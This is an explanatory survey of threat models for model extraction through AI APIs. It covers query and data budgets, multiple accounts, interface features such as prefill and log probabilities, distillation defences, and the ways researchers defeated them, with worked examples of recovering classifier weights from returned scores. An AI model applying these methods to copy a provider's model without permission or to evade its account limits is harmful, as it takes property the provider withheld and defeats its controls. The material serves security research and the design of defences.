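# Attacker Capability Models for AI APIs: Verification, Query Cost, Multiple Accounts and Adaptive Querying

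## Model APIs and the aims of those who attack them

A model API (application programming interface) lets software send requests to an AI model that runs on the provider's computers. Customers use these services to build chatbots, translation tools and coding assistants. The provider sells access to the model's answers but keeps its parameters, the numbers set by training, on its own machines, so customers cannot copy them as a file. However, every answer contains some information about the model, and someone who collects enough answers can use that information in ways the provider has forbidden.

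Model extraction means using a model's answers to copy its behaviour or recover its parameters without permission. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits the first extraction attacks to Tramèr and colleagues, who stole models from several online prediction services in 2016.

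### One request, from key to bill

The customer registers an account, and the provider issues a key, a secret string that the customer's software attaches to every request so that the provider knows whom to charge and whose limits to apply. The research organisation RAND lists restricting a model's interface to authorised users among the controls that mitigate model stealing. The software sends the key and a prompt, the text for the model to answer, to an endpoint, the network address where the provider accepts requests. A query is one request together with its answer. The business that built the application often places its own text, called a system prompt, before the end user's prompt. The system prompt sets the model's role and rules, and the end user normally does not see it.

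A tokeniser then cuts the whole text into tokens (short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score for that token as the next one. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

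A log probability is the logarithm of $p_i$. Suppose the vocabulary held only "yes", "no" and "perhaps", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the log probabilities would be about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41.

The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Customers can often influence the draw. A temperature setting divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, so a lower temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. A logit bias adds a chosen amount to the logit of a chosen token. The provider may also filter the prompt and the answer, and block or alter anything that breaks its rules.

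The API may return the text alone, or the text with log probabilities for the leading candidates at each position. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a study of how much training data such services leak, puts the usual maximum at 20 candidates. Log probabilities reveal far more than text does, even in the three-word example, where a single query returns the entire distribution. A customer who sees only text gets one word per query, and after repeating the query a hundred times would still know the probability of "yes" only to within about five percentage points. Language-model providers usually charge by the token, but *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) points out that prediction services often charge by the query.

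Some endpoints return an embedding instead of text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image, and inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. Search tools and some defenders use embeddings. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) turn incoming queries into embeddings and compare whole batches of them with ordinary traffic.

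Many extraction results concern classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier's logits and probabilities are over classes instead of tokens, but the other terms keep their meaning.

Most extraction works by distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Liang and colleagues write the procedure as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\; \Delta\big(f_\theta^{\text{student}}(x),\, f^{\text{teacher}}(x)\big)$$

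where $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of inputs, $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, and training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to shrink that distance. Nothing in the formula separates a company that distils its own large model into a cheaper one from an outsider who does the same to a competitor's. Authorisation makes the difference.

### Aim, knowledge and capability

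An attacker's aim is what they want from the model, their knowledge is what they already know about it, and their capability is what they can send to it and see of it. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of attacks on system prompts, states each separately. The aim is to recover the meaning of the hidden prompt. The attacker knows only that a language model sits behind a chat API. They can send any text and read the replies, within practical limits on rate and cost, but cannot see logits or weights. If the provider switched on log probabilities, the attacker's capability would change, but their aim and knowledge would not.

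The literature does not always distinguish an attacker's knowledge from its capabilities. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists three kinds of capability: domain knowledge (what the attacker knows about the task), deployment knowledge (what the attacker knows about the architecture, training procedure and training data) and model access (how many queries the attacker may make and how much each answer reveals). Only model access is a capability in the narrower sense.

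The blur is partly excusable, since knowledge and data can substitute for queries. In one of their experiments, the target was a classifier for photographs of house numbers, and the attacker had all 73,257 training images but none of the labels. Training only on images that the target had labelled gave 94.25% accuracy after 4,000 queries, while also learning from the unlabelled images gave 95.82% after 250. Few real attackers have the target's training images, though, and when Liang and colleagues tried this kind of learning against commercial services, it saved fewer queries than local experiments had suggested.

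### What attackers want

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for copying a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working model without the expense of building one, while an attacker doing reconnaissance wants a local copy to use in preparing a further attack. These aims require different kinds of copy, so success is measured differently for each.

The thief cares about accuracy, the share of inputs on which the student gives the correct answer. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, a student $f_S$ and a teacher $f_T$,

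$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f_S(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Reconnaissance calls for fidelity, the share of inputs on which the student agrees with the teacher, mistakes included:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f_S(x_i) = f_T(x_i)]$$

A teacher sorts ten messages into "spam" and "not spam", and gets the first eight right and the last two wrong. With two labels, a wrong answer can only be the other label.

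| | Messages 1–7 | Message 8 | Messages 9–10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | right | right | wrong | 8/10 | |
| Student A | right | right | wrong | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Student B | right | wrong | right | 9/10 | 7/10 |

Student B filters spam better than Student A but copies the teacher less closely. Student A is the better choice for someone who wants to learn which spam will get past the teacher, because it fails on the same messages.

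Fidelity and accuracy also diverge on commercial systems. Liang and colleagues extracted models from facial-expression services run by Amazon, Microsoft and Face++. Against Amazon's service, the data set of deliberately exaggerated expressions gave the highest fidelity of any they tried and the lowest accuracy. Amazon sorted faces into eight classes while the other services used seven, and this mismatch alone could make a faithful copy disagree with the data set's labels.

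High fidelity is also harder to reach by training. Jagielski and colleagues used small images of clothing to test an attacker with unusual access: the teacher's exact training set-up. Even when the student shared the teacher's random starting point and order of examples, the two models agreed on only 93.7% of ordinary test images, 73.6% of images altered to provoke errors and 65.7% of random noise images. Tiny irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic were enough to make two otherwise identical training runs produce different models.

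A stricter aim is to recover the parameters themselves. For many networks, the API's answers don't fully determine them. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. An attacker who sees only the answers can at best build a functionally equivalent model, one that matches the teacher on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for networks with one hidden layer by computing the weights directly, given logits at full 64-bit precision.

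They also proved that extracting one family of networks takes on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values each input can take and $k$ grows with the network's width. For 8-bit pixels and $k = 10$, that is about $10^{24}$ queries. The same work proves that checking whether two networks are equivalent, given both sets of weights, is NP-hard, a standard mark of computational intractability. Vassilev and colleagues cite it as proof that functionally equivalent extraction is NP-hard, but that is a different task. Both results are worst-case, and neither rules out efficient attacks on the networks that companies deploy. Some attackers want less than the parameters. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) mentions attacks that recover only high-level facts, such as how the owner trained the model.

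Other attackers want text that the provider meant to hide, such as a system prompt or training data. In *Just Ask*, the attacker seeks the system prompt and reads only replies. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) assumes an attacker with the same aim who can obtain log probabilities for a fixed set of tokens at each step of the answer. For training data, *Beyond Indistinguishability* counts an extraction as successful when the model generates a text from a protected set, either word for word or as an approximate match.

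A last group of attackers looks for inputs that cause mistakes, such as a slightly altered image that a classifier mislabels. Extraction helps because the attacker can search for such inputs on a copy, without querying the provider's API. The higher the copy's fidelity, the more likely it is that an input that fools the copy will also fool the original.

Extraction is the main concern here, and the other aims matter mostly where attackers can pursue them through the same interface as extraction. The two formulas above suit classifiers, whose answers either match or do not. They fit less well in more recent work on language models, because two paragraphs can differ in every word and still mean much the same thing. Liu and colleagues therefore define extraction from language models more loosely, as repeated querying to collect observations for approximating "the target model or its capabilities".

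### Why "black-box access" is too vague

Papers on all these attacks commonly say that the attacker has black-box access. In the NIST taxonomy, "black-box" describes what the attacker knows. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, a white-box attacker knows everything, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. The taxonomy lists the ability to send queries separately, under capabilities. The phrase "black-box access" combines knowledge and capability, and barely describes the capability.

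Two attackers can both be black-box, meaning that neither knows the model's architecture, and still have very different access. Calling a model safe or unsafe against black-box attackers therefore means very little unless we know which kind the tester had in mind. For example, an anonymous visitor to a free chat page might see only text and be allowed 20 questions a day, while a paying organisation might see 20 log probabilities per token and use a thousand accounts, each allowed 1,000 queries a day. In thirty days the visitor collects 600 replies. The organisation collects 30 million, along with about 120 billion log probabilities if each reply is 200 tokens long. These figures are only illustrative, but the distillation campaigns that AI companies described in 2026 also used many accounts. A limit on queries per account stops the visitor but barely slows the organisation, which can open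 more accounts. Withholding log probabilities doesn't affect the visitor, who never sees them.

### How NIST and MITRE classify query access

The current NIST taxonomy (March 2025) treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones. For predictive systems, query access is one of six attacker capabilities, along with others such as control of the training data or source code. The attacker submits queries and receives labels or confidence scores. For generative systems, query access is one of four capabilities and is defined in more detail. Vassilev and colleagues note that it varies with how much control the attacker has over generation, such as temperature or logit bias, and how much information the system returns, such as log probabilities or several alternative answers. They classify model extraction under "privacy compromise", which they use to cover a company's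 secrets as well as personal data. Their index gives extraction an identifier under predictive AI but not under generative AI, although the chapter on generative systems names it as an attack that relies on query access.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, and reproduces its entries on a companion site, D3FEND. ATLAS treats access to a model as a separate tactic. D3FEND's *AI Model Access* describes access ranging from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where a system gathers its data. Within that range, *AI Model Inference API Access* covers attackers with legitimate access to an API, and *AI-Enabled Product or Service* covers those who reach the model only through a product built on it.

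Extraction is listed elsewhere in the catalogue, among the ways to exfiltrate private information through an API. MITRE D3FEND's *Extract AI Model* briefly describes distillation, in which an attacker queries the model repeatedly, stores the answers and trains a separate model on them offline. It adds that the attacker may want the copy to avoid paying for each query, a motive that NIST does not discuss at length. The entries may change quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that their project helped develop more than 45 new or revised techniques and sub-techniques.

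The ATLAS entry for API access fits both the visitor and the organisation. NIST's definition comes closer to separating them because it covers what the interface returns, but it gives only examples of rich and poor access, with no levels for comparing two services. Neither definition specifies how many queries the attacker can make, how many accounts the attacker controls, whether each query can depend on earlier answers, or whether the attacker can compare several versions of a model. ATLAS recommends limits on queries, but as a defence rather than as part of the attacker's description. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) supplies some of the missing detail by describing each attacker with a query budget, a data budget and an interface profile.

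## Describing an attacker by queries, prompts and interface

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Lena Libon and four colleagues at ETH Zurich proposed describing the attacker as a triple, (Q, D, P), as a basis for testing defences against distillation. The query budget Q is the total number of queries the attacker can make. The data budget D is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has available. The interface profile P covers what the attacker can send, what the provider does to the answer, and what the attacker receives.

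Most earlier tests of such defences gave one number because the attacker sent every prompt once, so Q equalled D. *DistillGuard* (2026), which compares several defences, calls this the naive attacker, who also trains on every answer as received, without filtering. Its results are an upper bound on how well the defences work because, as the paper points out, a more sophisticated attacker can only do better, but the paper calls them a lower bound. Giving a single number is still common. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six extraction attacks and ten defences and gives every attacker a single query budget, normally 1,000.

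### Two budgets and a profile

Q and D are separate because an attacker needs different resources to get more queries than to get more prompts. Another query means paying the provider's charge and getting around any limits, while another prompt means finding or writing a question good enough to draw out a useful answer. An attacker with 1,000 prompts and 3,000 queries can ask every question three times, or repeat only the questions the model got wrong. With 3,000 prompts and 1,000 queries, the attacker has to leave most of the prompts unused and choose which to ask, either in advance or as the answers come in.

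D, the attacker's supply of prompts, can grow during an attack. In one attack that Liu, Zhao and colleagues test, the attacker starts from a few seed questions and expands them through templates and follow-up questions.

Libon and colleagues count only queries and prompts towards the attacker's budget. They treat everything the attacker does on their own machines as free, including cleaning up the answers and training the student, because a provider controls access to its API but not the attacker's hardware. Training isn't free in practice, but a provider that assumes it is will at least not underestimate the attacker.

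The interface profile has three stages:

- **Input channels.** Besides the prompt, these can include the system prompt, sampling settings such as temperature, the earlier turns of a conversation, and prefill, which lets the customer write the opening of the model's own answer.
- **Provider-side processing.** The provider may filter or redact an answer, cut it off at a maximum length, or replace the model's reasoning with a summary.
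- **Output channels.** The text always comes back. Some services add log probabilities or the model's intermediate calls to other software.

Providers decide separately whether to offer each interface feature, and they sometimes change those decisions. DeepSeek's API offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A result obtained under one attacker profile may therefore not hold for the same company's next model.

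### Antidistillation sampling

The framework's case study is a defence from *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), designed for models that write out a reasoning trace, the working before the final answer. These traces are good material for training another model. The defence shifts the teacher model's choice of each token towards text that still reads as plausible but makes a student model trained on it perform worse.

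The provider doesn't know which student the attacker will train, so it uses a stand-in called the proxy. Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's parameters and $\ell(\theta_P)$ its loss on some task the provider wants to protect, where a higher loss means worse performance. Now suppose the proxy trained for one small step, of size $\eta$, on a candidate token $x$. Its loss would change by

$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta \nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

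(All these probabilities also depend on the text so far, which the notation leaves out.) A positive $\Delta(x)$ marks a token that would harm the student. Computing this for every token in the vocabulary would be hopelessly slow, but there is a shortcut. As $\eta$ shrinks, $\Delta(x)/\eta$ approaches the inner product $\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P), \nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)\rangle$. The same inner product gives the rate at which $\log p(x)$ changes when the proxy's parameters move in the direction that raises its loss. The provider can therefore compute that direction, $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$, once and keep a second copy of the proxy that is slightly worse at the task. For each new token it compares the two copies:

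$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Tokens to which the worse copy gives a higher probability are the harmful ones. The teacher, with parameters $\theta_T$ and temperature $\tau$, then draws its next token from

$$p(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p(x;\theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary sampling. In the earlier three-word vocabulary, the teacher gave "yes", "no" and "perhaps" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose $\hat\Delta$ is −5, 0 and 10 for the three words and the temperature is 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the probabilities become 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27. With $\lambda = 0.2$ they become 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, which makes "perhaps" the most likely answer. If "yes" was correct, the defence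 harms honest customers as well as the attacker.

Savani and colleagues tested the defence with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The defence was not designed around the student, which belongs to a different model family from the proxy, but it still worked. The teacher could keep 70% accuracy while producing traces that left the student worse than if it had never trained on them. Getting the same effect by raising the temperature alone reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

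### The same defence against other attackers

Libon and colleagues kept the three models and the training set-up, and fixed D at 5,231 school mathematics word problems from GSM8K. They focused on values of $\lambda$ up to 0.107, where the teacher still gets at least 70% right. In the original evaluation, when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20%, the student's fell by about 40%.

The first attacker has Q = D = 5,231 and sees only text, as in the original test, but also uses free local computation. The defence often makes the teacher repeat nonsense at length, because once a repetition starts, each further repeat becomes more likely. Deleting the repetitions before training raised the student's accuracy well above the published figures and, at every strength in this range, above what it had without distillation. When another language model also removed stray tokens, teacher and student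 lost roughly equal amounts of accuracy, so the defence no longer hurt the attacker more than the customers. Removing improbable tokens after deleting the repetitions lowered the student's accuracy, and discarding traces with wrong answers barely helped.

The researchers next repeated a prompt whenever the answer was wrong. With Q still equal to D, this made little difference because each repeat used a query that could have gone to a new prompt. Repeats helped much more with a larger Q, and student accuracy rose as the researchers increased Q in steps to 4D. At the three weakest settings of the defence, 2D queries brought the student almost to the accuracy of one trained on undefended answers. Repeating queries to an undefended teacher gained almost nothing, which suggests that the improvement came from undoing the defence and not simply from having more answers to choose from.

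This strategy only works if the attacker can recognise a wrong answer. GSM8K comes with an answer key, but an attacker collecting legal advice or essays would not have one, and the triple has no entry for this difference.

It is also unclear what value of Q a tester should assume. Libon and colleagues suggest deriving it from how often honest customers would have to retry, since the defence gives them wrong answers too. They multiply D by the average number of attempts a customer would need to get a correct answer. If that average were 1.5, Q would be about 7,850. A stronger defence causes more retries and so allows the attacker a larger budget. At the stronger settings, this budget let the student recover almost all the performance it had lost to the defence. This evidence is slightly weaker than the evidence for the fixed budgets, because the researchers interpolated between measured values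 of Q. However, they averaged only over problems the teacher solved within 16 attempts, which understates the retries a customer would need.

Finally, they changed one component of P by letting the attacker prefill a very short opening to each answer. Student accuracy rose by about five more percentage points at every budget, and with the larger budgets it came close to the undefended level at every strength in the range. Prefilling helps because a small push from the defence changes the teacher's choice most easily when several tokens are almost equally likely. A fixed opening makes the rest of the answer more predictable, so the defence has fewer chances to divert it.

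These results cover only one defence, small models and school mathematics. The study did not vary D, and it did not test an attacker who has fewer queries than prompts or one who sees log probabilities.

### Weighting the answers

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, held the prompts, queries and interface fixed and changed only how the student learns. They model distillation as a game. The provider alters the teacher but has to keep it close to the original, or customers would suffer. The student then decides how much weight to put on each answer, staying close to the mix it received. For a given teacher, they prove that the student's best response is to weight answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in proportion to $e^{\beta v(x,y)}$. Here $v$ is the answer's value for learning, and $\beta$ sets how selective the student is. In the attack they ran,

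$$v(x,y) = -\big\langle \nabla L(\theta),\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x;\theta)\big\rangle$$

where $\theta$ are the student's parameters, $\pi$ is the probability the student gives to the answer, and $L$ is its loss on problems held back for checking. This is the inner product from antidistillation sampling with the sign reversed. The provider uses it to find tokens that would harm a student, and the attacker can use it to find the answers to play down.

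On GSM8K the results were as follows. The third row is a defence of their own, called Product-of-Experts.

| | Teacher accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, weighted | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowers a student's accuracy by 23 points when the student weights all answers equally, but by only 5 when it weights them unequally. Unequal weighting therefore removes more than three quarters of the claimed protection without any extra queries. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the protection shrinks from about 6 points to about 2. Allouah and colleagues call these figures a lower bound on what leaks, since an attacker who can also choose prompts or repeat queries would have more options.

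One experiment tested whether the student was merely learning to ignore visibly corrupted traces. Discarding those traces and weighting the rest equally gained only 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling. The weighting student, which discarded nothing, scored 15.7 points higher than the student trained this way. The large gains from deleting repetitions are consistent with this result, because that attacker kept the sound parts of a damaged trace instead of discarding all of it.

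Free computation can also include further training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, distilled small students from a teacher defended by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. Directly after distillation, these students did worse than one distilled from an undefended teacher. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with it, and they outperformed a student that had skipped distillation. The strongest setting left lasting damage, but it also made the teacher nearly useless. Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

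The student model had only half a billion parameters, so the numbers may not apply to an industrial attack. The order of training probably still applies, since developers of reasoning models commonly distil first and then use reinforcement learning.

### Other ways of altering every answer

Product-of-Experts is simpler than antidistillation sampling. It draws tokens from a blend of the teacher's and the proxy's distributions, $\pi_{\text{teacher}}^{1-\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ setting the mix. This lowers the chance of answers to which the teacher assigns much higher probability than the proxy does, on the theory that those answers contain what a student has yet to learn. It is faster because it needs no gradients. Its reasoning traces also seem easier for customers to follow. A language model graded traces from both methods on whether a reader could check each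 step, and more of the Product-of-Experts traces scored high. The model's grades agreed fairly well with a human's on a sample of 30.

A defence can do well on accuracy and still make the model less useful to customers. Allouah and colleagues examined another group's defence, which rewrites traces after the model produces them. With the defence, teacher accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, while the student's fell from 57.7% to 8.6%. But they found that the median trace in the published training data had shrunk from 240 words to 2. Traces that short gave the student almost nothing to learn from, and users could see very little of how the model reached its answer.

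Removing part of the reasoning may nevertheless withstand repeated queries better than adding noise. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tests a defence that deletes ten sentences from each trace against two attackers who query repeatedly and keep the most promising response. One gained practically nothing, and the other did nearly three points worse than an attacker who didn't select. That makes sense, because repeated sampling can produce a cleaner copy of a noisy trace but can't restore sentences that the provider deletes every time.

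Another recent approach changes the style of the traces. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that running such traces through DIPPER, a dedicated paraphrasing model, did not restore the student's accuracy. The paper describes this as a legacy attack, so it is a fairly weak test of the defense.

The strength of these defences is also hard to set. *Caliber* (2026) reports that the effect of a given strength depends on the architecture, so providers have to tune it by hand for each model. Allouah and colleagues had a similar problem when they replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with one half the size. With $\lambda$ unchanged at 0.052, the teacher's own accuracy fell to 21%, and they had to cut $\lambda$ to 0.027 to bring it back above 80%. Since such losses of accuracy affect every customer, some designers alter answers only for suspected accounts.

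### Equal budgets, different accounts

Libon and colleagues say that the three parts of the triple fully specify a threat model. This is nearly true for comparing defences that alter answers, but a provider deciding which controls to introduce needs to know more, because the triple includes only the total Q. They acknowledge that Q depends on money, account limits, monitoring and the attacker's skill at evading those controls, but the triple doesn't list these separately.

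Suppose two attackers each make 600,000 queries in 30 days, from the same 200,000 prompts, and see only text. One sends 20,000 a day from a single account. The other uses 1,000 accounts that send 20 a day each. Their triples are identical. Let $N$ be the number of accounts, $L$ the daily limit per account, $T$ the number of days, $M$ the attacker's money, $a$ the cost of setting up an account and $c$ the price of a query. Then, roughly,

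$$Q = \min\left(N L T,\; \frac{M - aN}{c}\right)$$

Give each attacker \$6,000, and let a query cost one cent. At first there is no account limit and accounts cost nothing. The provider then considers three controls, one at a time:

| Control | Q with one account | Q with 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Limit of 1,000 queries per account per day | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| Identity check that costs the attacker \$5 per account | 599,500 | 100,000 |
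| Price per query doubled | 300,000 | 300,000 |

The figures are invented, and a real attacker would change the number of accounts in response. Still, the provider can't fill in the table from (Q, D, P) alone. Each control gives the attacker a new Q, and the provider needs $N$ to predict it before choosing a control. The provider also needs to know what limits the attacker's queries. If account limits had kept an attacker to 600,000 queries with plenty of money left over, doubling the price might not change that number.

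The number of accounts affects detection too. Javaheri and colleagues distinguish defences that act on a single response, such as antidistillation sampling, from those that examine a batch of related queries. Spreading queries over many accounts hampers only the second kind, because the provider has to work out which queries belong together. In the example, one attacker sends 600,000 queries from one account and the other sends 600 from each of a thousand accounts.

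The triple also doesn't record whether an attacker is adaptive. An attacker who sends all 5,231 prompts at once and one who chooses each prompt after reading the previous answer can have the same Q, D and P. The framework leaves the strategy to the attacker, which is sensible for a stress test because a defence should survive the best strategy available. But if a provider delayed every answer by an hour, the first attacker would wait an hour in total, while the second, who sends one query at a time, would wait about 218 days.

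P also omits model versions, because it describes one service at one date. Describing an attacker who queries a model before and after an update therefore takes two profiles, and neither records that the attacker can compare the two sets of answers. A provider that wants to limit such comparisons has to list separately which versions each customer can reach and for how long.

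## What class labels, scores and log probabilities reveal

An API may return as little as a single label or as much as a log probability for any token the customer names. The more it returns, the more an attacker learns about the logits that produced the answer.

| What the API returns | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|
| A label | Which logit is largest |
| The top few scores | How far apart the leading logits are |
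| All the scores | How far apart all the logits are |
| The top few log probabilities, with control over token biases | How far apart any chosen logits are and, over many queries, all of them |

The last kind of access gives an attacker the same result as the third, but in more steps. It matters because language-model providers have offered it.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared what labels and scores reveal by copying several kinds of classifier. Four of the five prediction services it reviewed returned scores along with the label. An attacker can use those scores to extract the simplest models with basic algebra.

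### Solving for a classifier's weights

A logistic regression chooses between two classes. It multiplies each of an input's $d$ features by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

An attacker who receives $p$ can undo the last step:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The left side, called the log-odds, is a number the attacker can calculate. The right side is a linear expression with $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights $w$ and the intercept $\beta$. So $d+1$ queries give $d+1$ equations, which have exactly one solution if they are linearly independent.

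Suppose a lender's model scores loan applications on two features, income and debt, each on a scale of the lender's choosing. Three queries are enough:

| Income | Debt | Returned probability of approval | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8176 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |

The first row gives an intercept of 0.5. Subtracting that from the other two rows gives a weight of 1 for income and −2 for debt. The attacker can now score any application without the lender. For example, an income of 2 and a debt of 1 give log-odds of 0.5 + 2 − 2 = 0.5, or a probability of 0.6225. The attacker needs only three queries, even if the lender trained the model on a million past loans.

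On the two-class data sets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs tested. With more than two classes, or with a neural network, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker fits the copy to the scores by ordinary training. Copying small neural networks with 20 hidden units to over 99.9% agreement took about 5,400 queries on average.

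The researchers then attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two live services, Amazon and BigML. All five copies below matched their originals on every input tested.

| Service | Model | Data set | Queries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Circles (synthetic points) | 278 | \$0.03 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Iris (flowers) | 644 | \$0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Digits (handwriting) | 650 | \$0.07 |
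| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult (census records) | 1,485 | \$0.15 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | Set by the model's owner |

Three of the Amazon attacks needed extra queries because Amazon sorted numerical features into bins before applying the model, and the attacker had to find the edges of the bins first.

An attacker copies a decision tree by finding its branching rules rather than by solving equations. The tree applies a series of checks to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label and a score. The attacker can identify a leaf by that pair, which works best when few leaves share one. In the German Credit tree, only two of the 26 leaves had the same label and score. By changing one feature at a time and watching for a new pair, the attacker can work out the checks. BigML also accepted inputs with features missing, which let the attacker stop partway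 down the tree and reduced the number of queries from 1,722 to 1,150. Incomplete inputs also helped with trees in which many leaves shared a pair. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct pairs, and the copy still agreed with it on every test input, compared with about 92% when the attacker had to fill in every feature.

A copied model can also help an attacker reconstruct training data. Earlier researchers had recovered recognisable faces from a classifier trained on photographs of 40 people, using about 20,600 queries per face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the classifier with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the original again.

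### Labels only, and rounded scores

If the lender returned only labels, the three queries would give "approve", "approve" and "refuse", which fit infinitely many combinations of weights. The attacker would have to search for the boundary between approval and refusal. With income at 0, the model approves at a debt of 0 and refuses at a debt of 1, so the boundary lies between them. Querying the midpoint halves the range, and ten halvings locate the boundary to within a thousandth, at a debt of 0.25. The same search with income at 1 finds it at 0.75. Those two points determine the whole boundary, but finding them takes about 24 queries instead of three.

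Labels can't reveal everything that scores do, however many the attacker collects. Doubling the weights and the intercept would change the lender's probabilities but leave every label the same. That difference would matter to a thief who wanted to set interest rates by risk, but not to one who only wanted to sort applications.

In the experiments, the difference was larger than in this example:

| Target | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
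|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41, full agreement | 827, over 99% agreement |
| Logistic regression with more classes | 260, full agreement | 26,000, over 99.9% agreement |
| Small neural network | 5,410, over 99.9% agreement | 108,200, about 99% agreement |

An older method that searches for the boundary directly took about 2,050 queries in the two-class case, 50 times as many as the attack that used scores. Even so, at Amazon's price of \$0.0001 per prediction, 26,000 queries would cost \$2.60 and 108,200 would cost about \$11. Withholding scores therefore weakened the economic case for copying these models but didn't make copying impossible. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that the neural-network attack would be cheaper than paying for predictions.

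Rounded scores reveal less than full scores but more than labels. With probabilities rounded to two decimal places, the attacker in the loan example would calculate 0.49, 1.03 and −2.01 instead of 0.5, 1 and −2, which is close enough for almost any purpose. In the experiments on logistic regressions with several classes, rounding to four or five places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack using only labels. Rounding protected most of the classification trees better because it left more leaves with identical scores.

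Scores also help an attacker who distils a model instead of solving for its parameters. *Caliber* notes that a student model learns from far fewer examples when each one comes with the full set of scores.

### The hidden dimension of a language model

A large language model has billions of parameters, and its layers are too complicated for an attacker to write down and solve as equations, but its last step is linear. In March 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently showed that an attacker can use this linear step to learn something about the model.

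Before it produces logits, the model condenses the prompt $x$ into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden vector $g(x)$. It then multiplies this vector by a projection matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z(x) = W\,g(x)$$

The number $h$ is the hidden dimension, also called the model's width. It is usually much smaller than the vocabulary size. The open model LLaMA 7B, for instance, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

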